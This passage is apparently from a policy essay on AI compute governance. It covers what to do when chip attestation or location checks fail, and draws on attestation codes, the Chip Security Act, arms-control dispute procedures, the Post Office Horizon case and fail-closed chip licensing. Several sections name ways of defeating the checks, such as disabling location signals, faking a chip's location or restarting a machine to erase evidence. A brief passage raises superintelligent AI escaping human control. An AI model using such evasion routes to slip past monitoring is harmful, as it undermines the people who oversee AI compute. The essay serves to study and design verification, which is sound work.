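Part of the answer may be to give different people different amounts of detail. Ounsworth and Tschofenig distinguish the verifier, which examines the evidence, from the party that acts on the result, and they accept that the verifier often needs detailed evidence. A technical body could therefore keep the measurements and report only a broad finding to the governments. The governments would have to trust the body with their companies' secrets and trust a finding they can't check themselves.

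The parties could also delay disclosure until a check fails. At each check, the operator would give the verifier a hash of the full diagnostic record but keep the record itself. If the check failed, the operator would disclose the record, and the verifier could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since. Most records would stay secret. The agreement would need to limit how many records a verifier can open, since a verifier could otherwise learn more secrets by causing failures.

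### Results with more than two grades

A check can also give a reason for its result without revealing the underlying data. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI), an IETF draft by Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), proposes a common scale for reporting such reasons. The verifier can grade up to eight aspects of a machine separately, including its hardware, its configuration, the programs in its memory and the origin of its data. Each grade is a whole number from −128 to 127 and belongs to one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated (explicitly untrustworthy) or none.

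Several of the codes in the draft's May 2026 version correspond to distinctions an investigator would want:

| Code | Tier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | None | The verifier malfunctioned |
| 0 | None | The evidence is insufficient for a conclusion |
| 1 | None | The evidence contains elements the verifier can't evaluate |
| 33, for programs | Warning | Memory contains unrecognised code |
| 97, for hardware | Contraindicated | The verifier doesn't recognise hardware or firmware that it should |
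| 99 | Contraindicated | Cryptographic validation of the evidence failed |

Code −1 would be more useful than a plain failure, because the inspector would know to examine the verifier before accusing the operator. But a verifier can only report a malfunction that it detects, and the code is optional in the draft.

The tiers are less suitable for an agreement between states. A bad signature receives code 99, which is in the explicitly untrustworthy tier, even if corruption or a software bug caused it. An H100 with a repaired memory channel and an old driver might receive 97, in the same tier. This caution is sensible for a bank deciding whether to send its data to a machine, but a government that looked only at the tier would conclude from an innocent fault that the machine was untrustworthy.

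An agreement could keep the detailed codes and define its own tiers. It would also have to require verifiers to give reasons for their grades, because proving how a verifier reached a grade is outside AR4SI's scope. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page lists version 11 of AR4SI, dated October 30, 2026, as a working-group draft, not a published standard.

### When a chip does not answer

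Location checks show how little an investigator can learn from a missing proof. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

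Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main technical proposal. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip returns a signed reply that proves its identity. The server measures the time t between the two. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no further away than

distance ≤ (speed of light × t) / 2

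A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after 4 milliseconds, which includes travel both ways, puts the chip within 600 km of the server. A reply after 40 milliseconds allows any distance up to 6,000 km. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip has moved, because a busy network or a slow chip could also have caused the delay.

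A chip's failure to respond is even weaker evidence of a violation. The chip may be off, broken, disconnected from the network or in a warehouse awaiting installation, or a smuggler may have taken it to another country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that delay-based checks provide limited information about chips during shipping and storage.

The pattern of missing responses can narrow down the cause. If a whole data centre stops responding at once and its other services are also unreachable, a power cut or a broken connection is likely. If 200 chips from one shipment never respond, it is more plausible that they are sitting in a warehouse or have been smuggled. If one chip in a working server stops responding, it has probably failed.

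Unlike a failed re-run, a chip's failure to respond can have a simple remedy, because an honest owner can show the chip to an inspector. But a dead chip can't sign anything, so the inspector would have to rely on its serial number or another physical mark, and smugglers already relabel chips.

CSET's 2026 study, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, treats location checks as a source of leads. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the checks flag chips outside their intended locations for officials to investigate, and that they make smuggling more expensive. The study reviewed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. It assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria.

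The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and timed signals. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The team still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on a lead. Avellar likewise suggests using timed signals first and sending inspectors, or arranging a video inspection, when something looks wrong. A video inspection is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and AI can now generate a false feed.

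According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so it can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. It also can't show who is using a chip, and a well-resourced adversary might fake a chip's location.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers could disable the location signals or route them through other machines, while honest companies would spend their time reporting false positives. Rerouting a signed reply would only add delay, which makes the chip look further away, unless the other machine also held the chip's key. Disabling the signal is easier, and it produces the same silence as a dead power supply. The objection about false positives therefore has some merit if silence alone counts as a violation, but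 much less if silence only prompts a visit.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require such checks by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including timed signals and on-site audits (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

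Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. If an audit were following up on a silent chip, a smuggler with enough warning could borrow another chip or prepare an excuse.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not confirm his account. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China had also objected to a move to put the act and two other chip bills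 into the annual defence bill.

As of December 4, 2026, the act was not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The sponsors needed only his approval to attach the three bills to the defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's prospects are good.

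Hoefer wrote that the original bill would oblige chipmakers to report suspected diversions. If that duty survives, regulators will have to decide how long a chip may be out of contact before its maker must report it. A short limit would send inspectors to many broken servers, and a long one would give smugglers more time to move the chips.

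## Who should settle a dispute, and who must prove what?

An investigation may end without finding a cause. In the earlier example, the flagged operator still had about a one-in-three chance of being guilty after every test for a fault had come back clean. The outcome then depends on two rules. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be, from reasonable suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

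### Contracts, courts and sovereign states

A customer who rents chips from a cloud provider rarely has to prove anything after a failed attestation, because the customer can try another machine or switch to a competitor without anyone finding the cause. The burden of proof matters only if the customer wants compensation, which usually requires showing that the provider broke the contract. The Google Cloud customer whose H100 kept reporting the wrong value for measurement 9 would have struggled to show this without knowing what the measurement covered. A contract could help by requiring the provider to either explain a repeated failure or pay compensation for it.

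A company can't opt out of regulation, but a court can settle its disputes with the regulator. To punish the company, the regulator normally has to prove a violation. Under a licensing system, such as the one for new medicines, the company has to show that its product is safe, so doubt counts against it. The same unexplained failure could therefore leave a company unpunished under one law and without a licence under another.

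Two 2026 disputes between the AI company Anthropic and the US government show how much a court can matter, although neither involved a failed proof. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on March 26 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The administration later imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company blocked access to them for all users. The Cato Institute noted that the government gave no public explanation, so outsiders could not tell what Anthropic would have had to disprove.

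States in a dispute usually have no judge, so each decides for itself whether the other has complied. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides have consented to its jurisdiction, and rival powers seldom consent on matters of security.

### The court standard in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's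 control.

Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who check the company's models. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

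A failed compliance proof would rarely meet this standard. A mismatched firmware measurement does not show that a model is dangerous, let alone that the danger is imminent. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but being unable to verify a claim would not in itself count as one. Doubt would therefore favour the company. That is reasonable if most failed proofs are benign, but the company also controls most of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an evaluator chosen by the company may be the government's only source of information from inside it.

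After several days of criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough". It did not promise to change the court standard. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to prevent abuse of the power, but that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone.

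Anthropic's text was only a discussion draft. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, has been before the House since July and would set national standards for independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim considers the FRONTIER Act much stronger, partly because Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

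### How the superpowers handled ambiguous silos

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Neither side would admit inspectors, so each relied on satellites and other intelligence. The two countries created the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The commission had no judge and took no votes. The delegations met privately in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could volunteer information to reassure the other.

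In 1973, the United States found that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at several missile sites. Missile silos would have violated the freeze, but the Soviet delegation said these were hardened launch control centres. The Americans kept asking questions and watching, and the intelligence they gathered eventually supported the Soviet explanation. They closed the matter in early 1977, as the State Department told Congress the following year.

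The Soviet Union also complained that American crews were concealing missile silos by putting large shelters over them during construction work. The Americans said the shelters were for protection from the weather, but eventually made them smaller. Neither side had to admit a violation to resolve these disputes, and privacy made it easier to offer explanations and small concessions.

This patience would be riskier with AI. The Americans lost little by waiting because a silo stays in place for years. A forbidden training run could finish in months, and a restart can erase the evidence from a chip in minutes.

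The commission also had little success when one side was determined to deny a real violation. In 1983, American intelligence discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the missile defence treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989.

### A right to an answer

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, turned consultation into a procedure with deadlines. A state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification, and the other must answer within ten days. The first state can also ask through the treaty's 41-member Executive Council, which must forward the request within 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the state can ask for more, and the Council can have experts examine the matter. If doubts remain after 60 days, the state can request a special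 session of all the treaty's members. It can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, without taking the earlier steps.

A state can meet a deadline with an answer that clarifies very little. In October 2021, 45 states used the procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied within days, largely with questions of its own, and the 45 states remained unsatisfied. The treaty's strongest tool, the challenge inspection, has hardly been tested, because no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

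### Thirty-six hours, five days, twenty-four hours

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, adapted this procedure for AI. Their draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban large training runs and put most AI chips under monitoring. An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. A dispute would proceed as follows:

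1. A state notifies another of its concern and informs the Council and the head of the technical body. The concern can be an ambiguous situation as well as a suspected violation.
2. The other state acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within 5 days.
3. If that does not settle the matter, the first state can refer it to the Council. The Council shares what it knows and can ask the technical body to collect documents or hold closed technical sessions.
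4. If there is credible information about dangerous AI activities, the Council can approve a challenge inspection. The host must then grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile the site may be under surveillance, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it.

If the failed server from the invented data centre were in China and the United States gave notice at 7 a.m. on a Monday, China would have to acknowledge the notice by 7 p.m. on Tuesday and explain the failure by Saturday morning. Scher and colleagues chose a five-day limit instead of the chemical treaty's ten because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. They hope fast rulings will persuade states to wait before taking the forceful measures that another article permits.

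An honest operator might find five days too short. Zheng and colleagues reported that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect the hardware. On Saturday China might truthfully have to answer that it didn't yet know the cause, and the draft has no rule for such an answer. The draft could instead require the operator to hand over preserved logs and a plan for further tests by the fifth day, which an honest operator could do without knowing the cause.

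After the fifth day, the procedure has no deadline until the Council approves an inspection, so a dispute could stall there indefinitely. The 24-hour rule is stricter than the chemical treaty, which lets a host delay entry to the disputed area for up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country. A day gives a violator little chance to remove thousands of chips from a site under surveillance, but plenty of time to delete files. The operator would therefore have to commit to its logs regularly, before any dispute began.

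### A suspect with a veto

The Council can approve an inspection only by consensus. Because the draft does not require a suspect to abstain, China would have to vote for its own inspection if the United States suspected it of hiding a data centre. Both the inspected state and the state requesting the inspection would also have to approve the inspectors. The consensus rule seems to apply to verdicts as well, so a suspect on the Council could block a finding that it had broken the agreement. States outside the Council would have no vote with which to block an inspection or a finding.

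Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote. Other arms control treaties also prevent a suspect from blocking an inspection alone:

| Agreement | What an inspection requires | Can the suspect block it alone? |
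|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Consensus of the Council | Yes, if it is a member |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | Votes from at least 30 of 51 Council members | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A request, unless 31 of 41 Council members vote against it | No |
| New START, between the United States and Russia (2010) | A request, within a limit of 18 a year | No |

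Voting rules designed for a large council would not work for one with two members, because the accuser would decide alone if the suspect abstained. New START's approach suits two rivals better, because it gave each side a fixed number of inspections that did not need the other's approval. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, so its parties could drop the consensus requirement and keep the limit. A rival might use some of its inspections to look for trade secrets, but the limit would restrict how often it could try.

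Even an unconditional written right to inspect depends on the inspected party's cooperation. Russia stopped admitting New START inspectors in 2022, and the United States could not force it to let them in.

Scher and colleagues argue that the Council's structure reflects geopolitical reality, since any agreement would need both the United States and China to join. A veto would still leave other ways to investigate. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to chips in declared facilities, so they could investigate a failed attestation there without a challenge inspection. The two countries would also run their own verification efforts, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. The veto matters most for a suspected undeclared site, where routine monitoring can't help.

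### When refusal counts as evidence

A state that vetoed an inspection of its own territory would look guilty, but an agreement has to specify whether the veto has legal consequences. Baker and colleagues mention that the parties could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation.

North Korea is an example of the nuclear approach. In 1992, IAEA analysis of samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993, partly on the basis of satellite intelligence, the agency demanded a special inspection of two further sites, and North Korea refused. The agency's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council in April. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the board can make such a referral if the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion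 has taken place. The board therefore didn't have to prove that North Korea had diverted plutonium, because doubt counts against a state that prevents verification.

The argument for this rule is that refusal is a choice. An honest party benefits from an inspection that clears its name, while a violator has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. If refusing carried no penalty, every violator would refuse.

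How strongly a refusal to be inspected suggests guilt depends on how often honest operators would refuse. For the operator whose failed check left a 16% probability of guilt, a refusal raises that probability to 61% if 80% of violators and 10% of honest operators would refuse. If 40% of honest operators would refuse in order to protect their models or military secrets, the probability rises only to 28%. These rates are invented, but they show why an inspection should reveal as little as possible. Honest operators would then have less reason to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of guilt.

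In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Albania denied knowing about the minefield. The International Court of Justice held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. But because that control can keep evidence out of an opponent's reach, the opponent may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Britain refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it.

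An agreement could make refusal more informative by offering alternatives first. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover sensitive equipment or restrict access to parts of a site, but must then make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. In an AI data centre, the operator might let a joint team test only the disputed server, or re-run the work in a room that neither side controls alone. A party that rejected every option would have few innocent reasons left. Even then, penalising the refusal as a violation in itself would be safer than declaring that a secret training run had taken place.

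### Why an unexplained failure is different

Being unable to explain a failure is different from refusing to explain it. Even ByteDance's engineers, with full access to their own chips, could not explain every warning. Honest operators will often be unable to identify a cause, so a missing explanation is weak evidence of a violation. If violators left 90% of failures unexplained and honest operators 50%, a missing explanation would raise the probability of guilt from 16% to only 26%.

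A rule that treated unexplained failures as violations would also tempt operators who couldn't explain a fault to restart the machine before anyone noticed, or to invent a plausible cause.

The opposite rule, that a failure never obliges the prover to do anything, would leave the verifier helpless because the prover controls the machines. A rule can instead divide the burden between the two sides. The prover would have to preserve its logs, keep the suspect hardware, and permit the agreed tests, while the accuser would have to prove that a violation occurred. If the prover deliberately wiped a chip after being notified of a dispute, that would count as a refusal to cooperate.

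The draft by Scher and colleagues already divides the burden this way for broken chips. A state must treat a defective chip as working until the technical body has certified its destruction. The state has to account for the chip, which it can do, but does not have to show why it failed.

The draft also requires the parties to assume that any AI development that is unauthorised and exceeds the agreement's limits aims to create superintelligence. The parties then don't have to prove anyone's intentions, but they must first establish that the forbidden development took place, and a failed attestation can't establish that. If a state applied the presumption to the failure itself, it could treat a faulty memory channel as evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence.

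The draft is also vague about how much evidence each decision needs. It requires "credible information" before an inspection but sets no standard for finding a violation. It would make sense to demand little evidence for a request to preserve logs, because a mistaken request does little harm. Inspections would need more evidence, and sanctions much more.

### The Post Office Horizon case

British courts convicted hundreds of people on the evidence of unexplained discrepancies in a computer system. From 1999, the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of these branches, and their contracts made them responsible for losses. When Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. Some paid from their savings, and others signed off false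 accounts so they could keep trading.

The Post Office also had its own investigators and could prosecute people itself. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, gave a total of about 1,000 convictions across the United Kingdom. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of the people convicted, and other authorities prosecuted the rest. Some of them went to prison. The inquiry also heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

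A legal presumption made it harder for the subpostmasters to defend themselves. Under a 1984 law, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this requirement burdensome and of little use, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A defendant could shift the burden back to the prosecutor by producing such evidence, but subpostmasters saw only their own branch's figures, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's bugs.

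The Post Office repeatedly failed to disclose those records. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, asked the court several times for data that might have shown errors in the system. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer had received a report on a Horizon bug that caused discrepancies in branch accounts, but her defence did not get it.

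In 2013, the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had known of bugs but had not disclosed them. He warned that this put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. The convicted subpostmasters did not learn of his advice until 2020, during their appeals.

Courts began overturning the convictions after 555 claimants sued the Post Office. In December 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in an unreliable system as a certain loss and leaving the accused to prove that no loss had occurred. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed most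 of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland later passed its own.

The presumption about computers remained in force after the convictions were overturned. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform it, but the government had not replaced it by the end of that year.

A failed compliance proof is less specific than a Horizon shortfall. Horizon wrongly showed that a particular sum was missing, while a failed attestation indicates only that something did not match or did not arrive. Presuming that computers work properly would be even more harmful here, because it would rule out hardware faults and software bugs from the start and leave only tampering and violation as explanations.

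The evidence is also held by different parties. The Post Office made the accusation and kept the records, whereas an AI operator holds most of its own logs and could use secrecy to hide a violation. But the verifier has the checking program, and the manufacturer has the reference files and knows about past faults, so all three would have to disclose what they have. If the verifier knew of a bug in its program and kept quiet, an honest operator would be in much the same position as Misra.

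Compute accounting comes closest to repeating Horizon's mistake because it also produces a shortfall, which may result entirely from the verifier's assumption about utilisation. If an agreement presumed that the verifier's figure was right, an honest operator would have to prove that the missing hours never existed.

Many subpostmasters also recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, so each faced the accusation alone. Yet a surge of apparent thefts among people with clean records should have suggested a common cause. An AI agreement could guard against this isolation with a register of failed proofs, open to every operator and verifier, where an accused party could check whether the same failure had happened elsewhere.

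## What should be done while the cause is unknown?

Settling a dispute takes at least days, and engineers can need weeks to find a fault. Until then, the suspect chips either keep running or stop. Baker and colleagues list five responses to an ambiguous finding, from mildest to most severe: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive verification, a precautionary pause and a partial penalty. In this graduated response, the measures become more severe as evidence or refusal to cooperate accumulates.

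### From a question to a penalty

Baker and colleagues describe what each step involves but not how much evidence it needs, so the triggers in the last column are suggestions.

| Step | Cost to an innocent prover | What it prevents if the prover is guilty | Evidence that should trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | A few hours of engineers' time | Later changes to the prover's account | Any failure that a retry doesn't clear |
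| Focused investigation | Staff time and some disrupted work | Further violations on the suspect machines going unnoticed | An unexplained failure, or several at one operator |
| More intrusive verification | Exposure of code and other secrets | Use of secrecy to hide a violation | A positive sign, such as power use that the declared work can't explain |
| Precautionary pause | Lost computing time and interrupted services | Further violations on the paused chips | A credible sign of a violation that could do serious harm before the investigation ends |
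| Partial penalty | Money or rights lost because of a fault | A large violation split into several ambiguous ones | More unexplained failures than the agreed normal rate, or a refusal to cooperate |

Asking for clarification takes little effort, but it reveals to a guilty operator which machine is under suspicion. The verifier should therefore also demand that the operator preserve the logs and leave the machine running.

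In a focused investigation, the verifier applies its usual methods more intensively to the suspect chips, site or staff. If 1% of an operator's declared segments are false, re-running 30 at random would have a 26% chance of catching one, compared with 95% for the sample of 300 in the earlier example. A verifier probably couldn't re-run the larger sample for every operator all year, but it could for one operator for a week. Baker and colleagues add that the extra trouble gives operators a reason to avoid careless failures.

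More intrusive verification reduces secrecy. The compliance tests could report more detail, and people could then examine the declared code and data directly. The operator's employees would do this first, because they may already have access. The verifier's staff would read the code only if that review did not settle the matter.

The enforcing states can use a partial penalty, imposing either part of the normal penalty or all of it with some probability. If each unexplained failure cost a tenth of the full fine, a violator who split a project into ten ambiguous pieces would pay the whole fine, but an honest operator with five unexplained faults would pay half. Since most alarms are likely to be false, a single unexplained failure should not be enough for a penalty.

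### How fast a violation could happen

The urgency of a pause depends mainly on how many chips are under suspicion. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 16 H100 chips, working at half their theoretical speed, would need two years to perform that many. If speed grows in proportion to the number of chips, other groups of chips would need:

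| Suspect H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 8 | 4 years |
| 2,300 | 5 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours |

The failed server in the hypothetical data centre has eight chips, so it could not complete a forbidden run on its own during any plausible investigation. A cluster of 10,000 chips could complete one within the 36 hours the accused state has to acknowledge the notice.

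These times assume that the run starts when the alarm goes off. A run that started a month earlier might be nearly complete. The failed server might also be the only visible part of a larger project, so the verifier should count every chip that could have taken part, such as all those with a fast connection to that server. But crossing the limit would not in itself be a catastrophe, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low, at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024.

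### What a three-day pause costs

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the market price of renting an H100 at $2.82 an hour. Pausing a cluster of 10,000 H100s for three days would therefore cost about $2 million:

10,000 chips × 72 hours × $2.82 ≈ $2.03 million

With the newer B200, at $3.68 an hour, the cost would be $2.65 million. Actual costs may now be higher. The dated prices on the SemiAnalysis page end in the spring of 2026, when H100s without a long contract were sold out. In late November, Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rental prices had risen while the price of AI output had plunged.

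Pausing only the failed server would cost about $1,600. In the earlier example, a fleet of 100,000 chips had 36 false alarms a year. If each one stopped a cluster of 10,000 chips for three days, the fleet would lose $73 million and 3% of its computing time every year, compared with about $58,000 if each one stopped only a single server.

The rental price can also be compared with the harm a pause might prevent. At the 16% probability of guilt in the earlier example, pausing the whole cluster is worthwhile if it would prevent more than about $11 million of harm (0.84 × $2.03 million / 0.16). At a probability of 1%, the threshold rises to about $200 million. A serious violation of an AI agreement could easily do more damage than that, so the rental price is a weak argument against a pause when there is real evidence of a large violation.

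The rental price leaves out the harm to customers who depend on the chips, which could be much larger. It also leaves out the value of time to a company in a close race. A paused training run can resume from its last saved state, but the company will still be three days behind.

An innocent company might still prefer a pause to more intrusive verification, which could permanently expose its secrets to a rival's inspector. Baker and colleagues rank the pause as more severe, but the company could restart its chips after three days. An agreement could let the operator choose between the two, as long as either would stop the suspected violation. Reading the code doesn't stop a training run, so the operator of a large cluster might have to pause it until the inspectors had finished.

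### Should a missing proof stop the machine?

A fail-closed system stops when a proof is missing, and a fail-open system keeps running. Engineers usually choose whichever is safer. Railway signals turn red when a circuit breaks, because a stationary train is fairly safe. An aircraft engine has to keep running after a sensor fails, because a plane can't stop in mid-air.

A cluster that is training a model is like the train, since the operator can save its state and continue later. A cluster that answers questions for a hospital's doctors is more like the plane. An agreement could require operators to stop training but let other services continue, but after a failed proof the verifier may not know which kind of work the chips are doing.

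Some proposals would build a fail-closed rule into the chip by making it depend on a periodic licence:

1. A regulator signs a licence that names one chip and gives it an allowance, such as 30 days of use or a fixed number of operations.
2. The chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance as it works.
3. Before the allowance runs out, the operator asks for a new licence, and the regulator grants it if the compliance proofs are in order.
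4. If no new licence arrives, the chip stops or slows down.

With remote deactivation, a chip runs until it receives an order to stop. A smuggler could defeat this by disconnecting the chip from the network, whereas a licensed chip would stop when its allowance ran out. Licences would partly solve the problem of chips that don't respond to location checks. The verifier would not need to find out whether an unresponsive chip was broken or stolen, because it would soon be useless either way.

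This works only if the owner can't tamper with the counter or forge a licence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls that can resist covert attacks by capable states would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions could be ready within months.

The main risk of a fail-closed system is that an administrative error can cause an outage. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software caused mobile networks in several countries to fail. In Britain, about 30 million people on O2's network lost mobile data for most of a day. If a regulator's licence server broke down, or its signing certificate expired, every chip due for licence renewal would stop working.

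A faulty update could cause even more damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed one that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Although those computers crashed rather than being shut down deliberately, a bad reference file under a fail-closed rule could stop AI chips just as widely.

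### The power-off rule in the draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues is fail-closed, so the operator must power off AI hardware if the technical body concludes that current methods can't give "sufficient assurance" that it is not doing forbidden work. Inspectors or another approved method must then continually confirm that the hardware stays off. The draft also allows remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified".

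The rule's wording does not settle what should happen after a single failed proof. It refers to the adequacy of verification methods, so it seems to cover a type of chip that nobody can monitor reliably, and it could also cover one server whose attestation keeps failing. The technical body would have to decide, and any member of the Council could veto its decision. The rule could therefore fail open in practice if the suspect were the United States or China.

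A separate article lets the technical body pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. A missing proof alone does not meet this condition.

Powering off the chips, like a restart, could destroy evidence, including any unapproved program still in working memory. It would be better to disconnect the suspect machines from the network and block new work, but leave them on until investigators have copied what they need. The draft could allow a day or two for this before the final shutdown.

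American meat inspection shows that a fail-closed rule can work in an ordinary industry. Scher and colleagues note that plants may not slaughter animals without government inspectors present. When budget cuts in 2013 threatened to send the inspectors home and so close the plants, Congress gave the inspection service $55 million to keep the inspectors working. An AI agreement would need a similar commitment from the verifier. If chips must stop whenever a check is unavailable, the verifier has to keep its servers running and its reference files up to date, and should bear some of the cost when it fails to.

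### How far the argument from irreversible harm goes

The best reason to stop the chips is that letting them run may cause permanent harm, while the operator can turn them back on after a mistaken pause. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligent AI built with current methods could escape human control and cause human extinction, and that nobody knows where the point of no return is. Even a less dangerous model is hard to recall, because someone who has its weights can copy them to another country within hours.

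But a pause can also do permanent harm. A patient may die if a hospital's software stops during an emergency, and a small cloud company may go bankrupt. Scher and colleagues expect that states could shut down data centres without much collateral damage, which is plausible for people who live nearby but less so for customers. Phillips reports that use of AI has surged as prices have fallen, so the number of people who would notice an outage is probably growing.

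A default based on the number of suspect chips would be more reasonable than one rule for all failures, because the chance of a catastrophe depends on what those chips could do. Eight chips that would need four years to reach the training limit pose almost no risk of an irreversible step this week, even if the operator is guilty. If the argument from permanent harm applied to a risk that small, it would justify stopping every chip after every failure, because there is always some chance of a catastrophe. If 10,000 chips fail together and the operator can't show what they are running, a catastrophe is at least possible, and waiting five days for an answer would be reckless.

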